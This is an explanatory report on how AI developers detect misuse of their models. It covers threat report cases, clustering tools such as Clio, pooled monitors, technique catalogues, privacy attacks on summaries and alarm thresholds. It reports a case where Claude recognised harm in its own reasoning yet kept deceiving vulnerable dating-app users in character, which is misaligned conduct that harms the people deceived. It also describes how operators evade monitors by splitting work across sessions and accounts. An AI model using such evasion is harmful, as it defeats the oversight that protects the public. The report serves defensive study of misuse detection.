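In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were not only using AI to save themselves work but had also begun deploying malware that used AI to change its own behaviour while running. Anthropic documented the suspected state group's largely autonomous attacks in the same month. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing attackers' "industrial-scale application" of AI models.

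Anthropic later found that every class of actor had adopted the method. It did not say when each class did so, but one case suggests how quickly the method spread. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist used AI agents against political parties, media organisations and think tanks in Europe, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The method had therefore gone from a suspected state service to one motivated individual in roughly half a year. Anthropic found no connection between the cyber operations it described, and free software now reproduces much of the method, so banning the first group, however promptly, could not have kept the idea from spreading.

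In the cyber cases, Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none of Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against it. Some attackers chose models for their weaker safeguards. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model, which they judged to be less protected. A warning about a new method therefore requires a decision about every model still on sale, including the old ones. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers, but it hasn't published when anyone first proposed stricter protection for the older models or what happened to the proposal, so outsiders can't tell whether a decision came late.

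Google's two most recent reports show how quickly a reassurance about AI misuse can go out of date. In September 2026, according to CyberInsider, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system to find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) against real targets. A China-linked group had only attempted to build an autonomous agent for exploring targets. Ten weeks later, Google announced what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that studied newly published software fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired, and attacked without a human at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the victims appeared to include French media, entertainment and education websites.

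The November discovery doesn't strictly contradict the September statement. Google had said it hadn't seen hackers automate the search for unknown flaws, and these hackers had automated an easier job, working backwards from a published fix. But a busy executive who read in September that Google had not observed fully autonomous attacks could easily have concluded there was no hurry.

Whether a company has observed a type of misuse also depends heavily on what it can see. According to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), Google said in the same September report that it had seen no successful use of interactive AI bots in live influence campaigns. That month, Anthropic described an influence operation that used an AI agent to impersonate a real activist and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts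 did not realise the deception. Whether that operation succeeded is debatable, but something very close to what Google hadn't seen was already happening on a competitor's model.

Google's counts suggest that the problem is growing but don't show how much of the growth comes from AI. Otto reports that attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Noise has also increased. After software makers fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work and were probably written by AI, but analysts had to sort through them to find the few dangerous ones.

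### Operations that developers stopped too late

A few of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are warning failures by the ordinary definition, although Anthropic presents them as operations it disrupted.

The clearest breakdown was in Mali, where one subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers all three national mobile operators and roughly 25 million SIM cards, and the subscriber removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes dossiers on individuals. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the service already had the platform, which runs on local AI models and doesn't need Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that the ban stopped the design work but not the deployment.

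A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write software for guided weapons. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, partly because the group hid its purpose and divided the work among many sessions. The group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that doesn't depend on Claude. Here too, Anthropic banned the group after it had already received some help that a ban couldn't undo.

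A Chinese company ran a network of more than 20 dating apps that passed off AI personas as real people and charged users for messages. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary roleplay service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. But in a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning and still replied in character, including to users who had disclosed serious illness or distress. As with the FBI's Phoenix memo, the observation was correct and recorded but had not reached anyone who could act on it.

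In each of these cases, the parts looked more innocent than the whole. Anthropic makes the same point about a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to buy goods with military uses. Each price request and supplier search was mundane by itself, and the concealment became obvious only when investigators saw the whole supply route. Facebook had the same problem with "Stop the Steal", and it is probably worse for an AI developer because an operator can split a project into as many conversations as they like.

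### How Anthropic found its cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes 44 operations, counting each newly reported group and each biological case once. It does not disclose what led investigators to 30 of them.

| Area | Cases | How Anthropic found them | What it disclosed about timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 6 | Not stated | Attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks; another campaign ran on stolen keys for a month |
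| Influence operations | 9 | Internal investigations (5), internal detections (2), outside tips (2) | One early sign, dated September 2025 |
| Surveillance | 10 | Not stated | One operation was still at the pilot stage |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | Internal investigations (4), not stated (2) | One operation began in mid-May 2026 |
| Biological misuse | 5 | Classifier (1), not stated (4) | One researcher used Claude for several weeks |
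| Fraud | 1 | Not stated | Activity measured over two weeks |
| Model copying | 7 | General methods only | Activity measured over periods from two weeks to about three months |

The influence section does best because it was written to explain how each case was found. It does so for all nine cases, apparently without revealing much to the people being tracked, so secrecy can't be the only reason such explanations are missing elsewhere.

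Even there, the phrase "internal investigations" leaves out what first made an investigator suspicious, such as an automated alert, an odd payment record, or a hunch while reading about something else. Anyone dividing a budget between classifiers and human investigators would want to know which it was.

None of the 44 cases includes both the date the misuse began and the date Anthropic recognised it, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. The period the report covers, December 2025 to August 2026, sometimes gives a rough upper limit. For example, a Russian team began work on a drone swarm in mid-May 2026, so Anthropic must have stopped it within about three and a half months.

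On 11 September 2025, a network of roughly 70 fake news sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other, which Anthropic lists as a sign of coordination. Anthropic can't have banned the network before December, at least eleven weeks later. It isn't clear whether investigators noticed the articles that day or found them later while reconstructing events. Anthropic considers the disruption early because the network hadn't built a real audience. That description is fair, but the network had already published at least 8,913 articles.

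How long misuse lasted is a poor measure of how long it took to detect. Attackers used a stolen key for three weeks, but they might have stopped because Anthropic spotted them, because the key's owner cancelled it, or because they moved on to another key. A warning team would deserve credit only in the first case.

### What developers' own reports cannot show

Developers choose which cases to publish, and they naturally choose operations they stopped. The published cases therefore show a 100% success rate however many operations developers missed, so readers can't use them to estimate what share of operations developers catch.

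The choice also affects which kinds of failure become visible. OpenAI's letter about Tumbler Ridge followed a mass shooting and a meeting with Canadian ministers, and the dispute over GPT-5's risk rating became public through a newspaper. In both cases, staff had raised a concern and the company had decided against the stronger response. Threat reports sometimes disclose that a safeguard missed something. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude had complied with Chinese state surveillance work across many sessions without intervention. But these reports hardly ever describe a warning that a manager read and rejected. Someone who learned about AI misuse only from them would conclude that detection is the weak point, and would probably devote too little effort to getting decisions made.

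The operations in the reports are also likely to be the careless ones. Google found one credential-stealing platform because its operators had left a server exposed, according to CyberInsider. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to hide their location from Anthropic, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude. Anthropic observes that openly malicious intent often indicates an unsophisticated actor. Techniques that work well on the published cases may therefore work less well on people who take more care to hide.

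Counts taken from a defined population are more useful than selected cases. One such population is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. Its staff summarised each account's activity and sorted the techniques by a standard scheme. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives some idea of how much innocent work surrounds the worrying kind. But the search covered only users whom Anthropic could connect to those institutions, and the 832 accounts include only those it caught.

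Reports of AI misuse leave out cases that no one has detected. In *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (Axios, 2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that for every zero-day his team could trace back to AI, there were "probably many more out there", though he did not estimate how many.

A developer could roughly estimate how many operations go undetected with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose that a company's own detectors find 40 operations in a year, and that outside partners, working independently, report ten on the same platform. If the detectors had already found four of those ten, they seem to catch about 40% of operations, which puts the total near 100. Together the company and its partners know of 46, so about 54 remain undetected. This estimate is probably too low, because both sides probably tend to notice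 the same careless actors.

Anthropic's report mentions two outside tips, one from a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group and the other from OpenAI. It credits each with leading Anthropic to an operation, so Anthropic's own detectors presumably hadn't flagged either one. Two cases are too few for the calculation, and Anthropic would have no reason to credit a tip about an account it had already banned. It would need to record every tip it received, including redundant ones, and whether its own systems had already detected the activity.

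## How can a developer detect a kind of misuse it has not yet defined?

To detect misuse it has not yet defined, a developer has to look for activity that is odd or suspiciously well coordinated. Most detection starts with an idea of what to look for, so it can miss misuse that nobody thought of in time. For example, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* reports that staff testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer found it could help people produce and spread spam, so they built ways of detecting spam before the launch.

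### What classifiers miss

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Developers might train one on conversations about fraud and ordinary conversations, so that it gives high scores to whatever resembles the fraud. Its score for a new kind of misuse is more or less accidental. It may be high because the new method shares some vocabulary with an old scam, or low because the messages read like customer service.

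*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem. A classifier scores each interaction separately, but some harm arises only from many interactions together. Suppose a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The request is the same either way, so more training on single requests won't help. A developer also can't have people read everything its classifiers let through, because there is far too much of it and most of it is private.

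An operator can also spread the work over many accounts, so that even one account's entire history reveals little. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use.

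Social media researchers faced this problem before AI developers did. *TeleTwin* (2026) recounts that they first looked for individual automated accounts, but turned to looking for coordination between accounts because sophisticated operations mixed automated accounts with ones run by people. AI developers are now also turning from individual accounts to coordination between them.

### How Clio groups conversations

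Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) is the best-documented tool for finding undefined patterns in AI use. It uses clustering, in which software sorts conversations into groups without preset categories, and analysts then check whether any of the groups look strange. Clio works in five steps.

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted done, while leaving out private details.
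2. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then divides the answers into a chosen number of groups, placing each one in the group whose centre is nearest.
3. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description. Clio also arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen broad subjects and work down to thousands of narrow ones.
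4. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a model removes descriptions that still contain private information.
5. Analysts browse a map of the remaining groups, which they can colour by size, growth or safety score, and pass anything suspicious to investigators.

Because Clio compares meanings, it can group requests that share almost no words. It costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects they already knew, and it recovered the right broad category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio describes ordinary traffic accurately, but noticing a rare and hostile subject is harder than recovering known ones.

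Clio has nevertheless found real misuse. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found coordinated abuse when they examined the accounts together, and they removed the accounts. Another group of accounts used the same complicated instructions to get sexually explicit role-play, and a third was reselling access to Claude. These operations were all large and fairly mundane, so we can't infer from them how well Clio would detect a small, dangerous one.

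Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's classifiers. They asked a model to rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups where its ratings disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a sword does. A team can notice such errors more easily in a group of similar conversations than in scattered complaints.

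When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, the company switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see these results, and they review the conversations before acting. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically because of a Clio group.

### How Anthropic uses it now

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers designed their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. Groups at Stanford and Oxford studied how people collaborate with Claude and how they feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time Claude saves programmers. None of them had set out to find misuse, but some of their results revealed violations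 of Anthropic's rules. When that happens, Anthropic's standard practice is to pass the grouped data to its Safeguards team. Outside studies are useful for finding unexpected misuse because outsiders ask questions that a misuse investigator wouldn't think to ask.

The group labels need careful reading, though. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warned its partners that labels tend to overstate harm. The labelling instructions favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. For example, Claude may label ordinary guidance about the law "uncredentialed legal advice". An investigator who takes such labels literally will waste time and may come to ignore the labels.

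Group sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, so a suspicious group may double in size from one month to the next even if the misuse hasn't grown. Anthropic recommends using a classifier to count conversations and using the groups to understand what each category contains. A warning team would therefore use clustering to discover a pattern, then define it and build a classifier to measure whether it is spreading.

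### Why an early pattern may not form a group

The rule that discards small groups protects people's privacy, but it also hides new misuse, which starts small. Suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations a month and clusters a random sample of 250,000, or one in 400. If a new scam appears in 2,000 conversations that month, about five of them will be in the sample. With a minimum group size of 50, the scam would have to grow to about 20,000 conversations a month before it was likely to appear in the results.

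Switching off the minimum, as Anthropic does for safety, only partly solves this. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so the five odd ones will probably end up in a much larger cluster that they slightly resemble, whose label doesn't describe them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for rare but serious patterns, "such as a single example of extreme misuse".

It helps to narrow the traffic before clustering it. After Anthropic launched computer use in October 2024, it ran Clio on a large sample drawn only from conversations in which Claude was operating a computer. Before the American elections that year, it did the same with conversations about politics and voting. In the example above, suppose that the scammers all depend on a new tool that appears in 500,000 of the 100 million conversations. A team that clustered all 500,000 would include all 2,000 scam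 conversations instead of five. However, the team has to guess which slice to examine. Launches and elections are sensible guesses, but a team that examines only those will be late to detect misuse that starts in an old product when no major event is happening.

### Reading one user's activity as a whole

Clio analyses activity across many users. Sumers and colleagues developed a companion method for harm that builds up within one user's activity. A model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It then processes hundreds of those summaries together and reports on what the user seems to be doing overall, citing particular interactions so that a human reviewer can check them. This report should reveal a click farm, since it would cover hundreds of clicks at once.

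The developers gave the model a list of harms and told it to also flag obviously harmful activity that wasn't on the list. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't cover. The buyers were probably testers, because the worst behaviour the team reported among real users was some advertising spam. This is valuable evidence that a capable model can fill gaps in a list of harms. But buying explosives is a well-known kind of misuse, and a harm that nobody has ever described would be a harder test.

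Reviewers judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to decide whether harm was involved. The method's main weakness is that it usually combines activity from only one user at a time, so the activity of an operator with a thousand accounts would be split across a thousand separate reports that might each look unremarkable.

### Pooling weak suspicions across accounts

Investigators can connect activity from different accounts by hand, but usually only after it has happened. Anthropic identified the largely autonomous attacks of 2025 by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that tries to do this during an attack.

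An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then computes an embedding of the request and compares it with the centres of the existing groups. If a centre is close enough, the request joins that group, and otherwise it starts a new one. This is much faster than re-sorting everything, as Clio does, because the system compares each request with a limited number of centres instead of every earlier conversation.

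The system keeps the most suspicious requests in each group, whichever accounts they came from, and adds up the highest scores. Suppose the monitor refuses a single request at a score of 0.9, and a group needs a total of 2 before a second model reviews it. Five related requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.5, would pass individually, but their total of 2.5 would trigger a review. The second model then reads the related requests side by side and decides whether they belong to one harmful project. It also reviews any single request that looks quite suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright.

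Few requests reached the second model, so the delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic. Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyber attacks among harmless conversations, mostly from coding agents, and compared their system with a monitor that evaluated each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
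|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Pooled across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Pooled across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The pooled monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, counted in the attacker's steps. On one measure, it needed about 25 harmful steps to catch an attack, compared with about 37 for the ordinary monitor. Stopping an attacker earlier usually limits the damage, but these figures don't measure how long it takes to recognise a new misuse pattern.

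Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, though the table doesn't show this clearly because its rows have different false positive rates. Presumably the groups fill up with innocent requests that happen to look alike. This is worrying because the real ratio of harmless to hostile accounts can be much higher than a hundred to one. If ten accounts in a million run a scam, there are about 100,000 harmless accounts for each hostile one, far more than in the experiment.

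Ordinary users also act alike, for instance when hundreds of students ask about the same homework problem before a deadline. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found that monitors that judged each account separately caught almost no coordinated copying of a model. But the paper also found that a coordinated group stands out only if it is more distinctive than every harmless group.

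The pooled monitor is better at detecting known harms arranged in new ways than at detecting new kinds of harm. Its first stage scores requests for cyber misuse, so if every part of a new scheme scores zero, the combined score will also be zero. A developer could have the first stage score something vaguer, such as whether a request is strange for its context. That would catch more kinds of misuse but also flag many more harmless customers who make unusual requests, so the choice depends on how many false alarms the team can investigate.

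### What a catalogue of known techniques leaves out

Once investigators have found misuse, they need to describe it consistently enough to notice when it changes. In cyber security, the usual vocabulary is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used it in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* to classify the activity of 832 of the accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse, producing 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

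Most of the accounts had used Claude to prepare attacks. Of these accounts, 560 had asked for help developing malicious software, but only 54 had used Claude for lateral movement (getting from one machine to another inside a network they had already entered). Over the year, the balance shifted somewhat from preparation towards work inside victims' networks. A catalogue of known techniques is good for spotting a shift like this, which can itself be a warning.

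Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them because they want to see cases where one factor is missing or unknown. For example, a beginner with no bad intentions might experiment with a coding agent and accidentally produce dangerous software. On a scale from 0 to 1, the case might rate 0 for the actor, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.9 for potential impact. Multiplying these ratings gives zero, but adding them with equal weights gives 60 out of 100, so someone reviews the case.

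That choice makes sense for a warning team because early cases are usually incomplete. The score reflects how concerning its designers consider a case, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts they rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they note that better detection may have contributed.

An analyst who saw only a list of ATT&CK techniques would have had little reason to pick out the most dangerous account in the data. That account belonged to the suspected state group that ran the autonomous attacks of 2025, and it received the maximum score of 100. It used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk accounts. The group stood out because it had an AI agent choose and link the techniques with little human involvement, and ATT&CK has no entry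 for that behavior.

Guru and colleagues selected accounts that they knew enough about to map, then recorded what they could match to an entry in the catalogue. Behaviour with no entry had no obvious place in the results, so the fact that all 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue is little evidence that it is nearly complete. Anthropic similarly warns users of Insights that Claude will name a problem in every conversation if the question forces it to, so the list of answers should include "nothing notable". A catalogue of techniques needs an equivalent entry for "doesn't fit". If analysts count the cases they put there and reread them every month or so, a rise in the number would be one of the better signs that something new is happening.

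To address this gap, Guru and colleagues are developing ways to detect autonomous behaviour that the ATT&CK catalogue doesn't cover, and are discussing with MITRE how to expand it. Even an expanded ATT&CK would still be a catalogue of cyber attacks, so it would cover little of what a propaganda network or a fake dating app does.

### Leads from outside the platform

People outside the developer sometimes already know about misuse that looks harmless to the developer. The victim of a romance scam knows that the money is gone and the lover never existed, while the developer may have seen only affectionate messages. Security researchers find malicious software on victims' machines and can sometimes tell that a model helped write it. Other companies see the parts of an operation that take place on their own services.

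Anthropic attributed the campaigns that used the 24,000 accounts partly through technical evidence such as internet addresses, and partly through industry partners' reports of similar behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. The partners helped to establish who was responsible, but that doesn't mean they noticed the campaigns first.

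Criminal forums may provide earlier leads on misuse that is sold to other criminals. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and services selling synthetic identities as powered by AI (Anthropic, 2025). Sellers have to tell other criminals that their services exist, so an investigator who reads the advertisements may learn of a method before its traffic stands out in the logs. But sellers exaggerate, and the phrase "powered by AI" helps to sell a scam kit, so a team that searches for misuse based on an advertisement still has to confirm that it is real.

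There is little evidence about how often outside sources provide the first lead. The two outside tips that Anthropic credited in its September 2026 report both came from professional investigators, one at a rival developer. Victims may be less useful sources, since they rarely know which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one.

Outside leads don't depend on the developer's own monitoring. A developer's classifiers, clusters and investigators all work from the same logs and may share the same blind spots, whereas a bank or a hospital notices harm through its own work. A lead also makes the search much easier, because finding accounts that resemble a known bad one is easier than finding something odd among millions. Services can also exchange digital fingerprints of harmful files, but these only find copies of material that somebody has already identified. To receive leads,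 a developer needs a way for strangers to reach its investigators. The FBI's experience with the Democratic National Committee's help desk suggests that a general contact form is not enough.

### What this monitoring costs in privacy

Every method that analyses a developer's own traffic includes the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Summarising and grouping conversations is meant to reduce this intrusion. Tamkin and colleagues reported encouraging tests, including an audit of 5,000 conversations that found no private information in the final group descriptions. Two studies from 2026 suggest that summaries can leak more private information than these results imply.

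In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted distinctive strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations, then used software to group and summarise them. When the summaries quoted examples from the conversations, planted strings leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Mehta stopped the leaks by deleting anything that looked like an identifier and withholding groups of fewer than 25 conversations. Clio writes descriptions instead of quoting, so its leak rate should be far lower. The loss of small groups is more relevant to a warning team, because Mehta's fixes reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32 by removing the small ones.

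In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio. They mixed artificial medical conversations with real ones from a public collection, and posed as an outsider who could add conversations to the data and read the resulting summaries. The outsider knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the patient's disease. With Claude models running the system on about 1,000 conversations, the outsider succeeded for 39% of the patients, compared with 22% for an educated guess without the summaries. These runs left out Clio's final privacy check, but such checks missed major leaks when the researchers tested them separately.

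Larger samples protected people much better. When the sample had 100,000 conversations and the outsider knew five symptoms and answered only when certain, the attack exposed 2% of the patients. Annamalai and colleagues still consider that a serious breach, because every answer the outsider gave was correct.

Anthropic regards the attack as possible but impractical, because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards, planted conversations would have to survive random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, and people review the results. It also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results, and they identified none. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't rule out their attack, because outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance and add conversations to it. Both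 sides could be right, because the audit is decent evidence that someone who only reads the published summaries will learn little about any individual, but much weaker evidence about someone who also interferes with the data.

Anthropic's auditors linked one group to a popular open-source project, and the company now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. Larger minimums will protect users but make the research studies less likely to reveal a new kind of misuse while it is small.

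With a stricter form of protection, we can calculate how much privacy limits detection. *Urania* (2025) describes a system similar to Clio that offers differential privacy, which guarantees mathematically that the published results would be almost the same without any one person's data. In the simplest form of differential privacy, removing one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the designer chooses, and removing k people changes it by at most e^(kε). With a strict setting of ε = 0.1, five people can change a probability by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. This limit applies equally to five patients and five scammers, so if a report of a new scam would appear by chance 1% of the time without the scammers' data, it can appear at most 1.65% of the time with it.

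A developer therefore can't rely on anonymous summaries alone for early warning. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that in Clio's general use, its employees have no access to raw conversations and never analyse a particular person's behaviour. It can't promise the same for the safety runs, because their purpose is to find particular accounts. In those runs, users' privacy depends on how few people have access, what reason they need, and whether anyone checks how they use it.

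Detection also depends on how long the company keeps the data. Anthropic now requires queries to its Fable model to be retained for 30 days so that it can detect misuse, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. A developer can't connect today's odd request with one from three weeks ago if the older one has been deleted. Clio's safety runs, as Tamkin and colleagues described them in 2024, excluded some trusted organisations whose agreements barred Anthropic from retaining their data. Clio would not find misuse of those organisations' accounts, so the first warning would probably have to come from the organisation or a victim.

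## How sensitive should the alarm be?

Every detector has a setting for how suspicious an account must look before it alerts investigators. If the setting is too sensitive, they spend their time on harmless accounts, and if it isn't sensitive enough, they learn about new misuse late or not at all.

### Why most alarms about rare misuse are false

Suppose a developer has 100 million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to a new misuse pattern. A detector that catches 90% of those accounts and has a false positive rate of 0.1% will flag 900 of them, along with about 100,000 harmless accounts. A flagged account therefore has less than a 1% chance of belonging to the pattern.

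Suppose investigators review all the flagged accounts, recognising 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirming 1% of the harmless ones. Their review leaves 810 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. If the developer banned all these accounts, it would still ban more innocent customers than guilty ones. Another review of the same quality would remove nearly all the false cases, but by then the team would have missed 271 real cases in total.

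| Stage | Accounts in the pattern | Harmless accounts | Chance that an account belongs to the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After a second review | 810 | about 1,000 | 45% |
| After a third review | 729 | about 10 | 99% |

Making the detector catch more real cases would barely help. If it caught 99% of them, a flagged account would still have only about a 1% chance of belonging to the pattern. Halving the false positive rate instead would nearly double the original chance.

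These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that mistakes in one review are independent of mistakes in the other. But the harmless accounts that reach the investigators are the ones that look most like misuse. If investigators wrongly confirmed 5% of them instead of 1%, about 5,000 harmless accounts would remain, and the chance that a confirmed account was really misuse would be 14%.

A larger share of the same detector's alarms would be correct if it were looking for something more common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). At that base rate, 100 million accounts would include 150,000 real cases. The detector would flag 135,000 of them along with about 100,000 other accounts, so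 more than half of its alarms would be correct. A developer can't assume that a detector will work well on a rare problem because it works well on a more common one.

### When to act on an alarm

How likely misuse has to be before a developer acts depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an account really belongs to the pattern, F the cost of a false alarm (acting against a harmless account), and M the cost of a miss (failing to act against a real one). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, since it is a mistake only if the account is harmless. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

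p > F/(F + M)

If missing a case of misuse does as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act when misuse is more likely than not. The threshold drops to a 1% chance of misuse if a miss does 99 times as much harm.

The threshold differs between actions because F, the harm from a false alarm, differs. An unnecessary investigation takes some staff time and intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy. A mistaken ban can cut a customer off from their work, and a mistaken referral can bring the police to an innocent person's home.

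| Action | Cost of a false alarm (F) | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | 1 | 0.5% |
| Ban the account | 100 | 33% |
| Refer the user to the police | 800 | 80% |

Given the harm each kind of mistake would do, the 0.9% chance after the detector is high enough to open an investigation but far too low for a ban. The 45% chance after the second review justifies a ban but not a referral. If the team used 80% as the threshold for every action, it would never open an investigation, while a threshold of 0.5% would lead it to report about 100,000 harmless customers to the police.

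An investigation also gives the team better information for the next decision, which is another reason to start one early.

M should include only the harm that the action would prevent. Banning someone who is planning a shooting may prevent very little, so M for a ban can be small even when M for a referral is very large. F rises when staff are scarce. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 100,900 flagged accounts would occupy about nine people for a year. If the team has three people, each harmless account they review takes time from one that might be a real threat, and the threshold has to rise until they can keep up.

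### What waiting costs

Suppose a pattern starts with 10 accounts and doubles every week. An alarm set at 40 accounts goes off after two weeks, and one set at 640 goes off after six. Each doubling of the setting delays the alarm by another week. If it then takes three weeks to retrain a classifier, the pattern will have grown to 320 accounts by the time the fix is ready with the early alarm, and to 5,120 with the late one.

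Waiting improves the evidence. With the same detector and second review, a pattern of 40 accounts would produce about 32 real cases among roughly 1,000 false ones, so a confirmed account would have only a 3% chance of being real. At 640 accounts the chance would be 34%, just enough to justify a ban given the costs above. But 3% is already enough to justify an investigation, so the team can start learning about the pattern at 40 accounts instead of waiting four weeks for it to reach 640.

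Real patterns don't keep doubling, and many presumably die out without anyone intervening. If only one in ten of the patterns that reach 40 accounts goes on to spread, an alarm set at 40 will be wrong nine times out of ten. By the decision rule, acting on the alarm is still worthwhile if missing a spreading pattern does more than nine times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. This is almost certainly true when the response is an investigation.

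### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The calculation so far assumes that a false alarm doesn't affect how people respond to the next one. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers in most safety-critical workplaces set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Most of the resulting alarms are false, and operators who often experience this may trust the system less and respond more slowly. If so, each false alarm also makes later misses more likely, which makes F larger than it looks.

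Hospitals provide much of the evidence for this effect. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025), a review of the research, reports that staff came to mistrust alarms, responded late, turned down the volume, or switched the alarms off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 found positive ones and four were mixed. The worst consequence was that staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was deteriorating.

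There is also evidence from weather warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States between 1986 and 2004. They found that, with other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. The effect was large, though these places may differ in ways the statistical model didn't capture.

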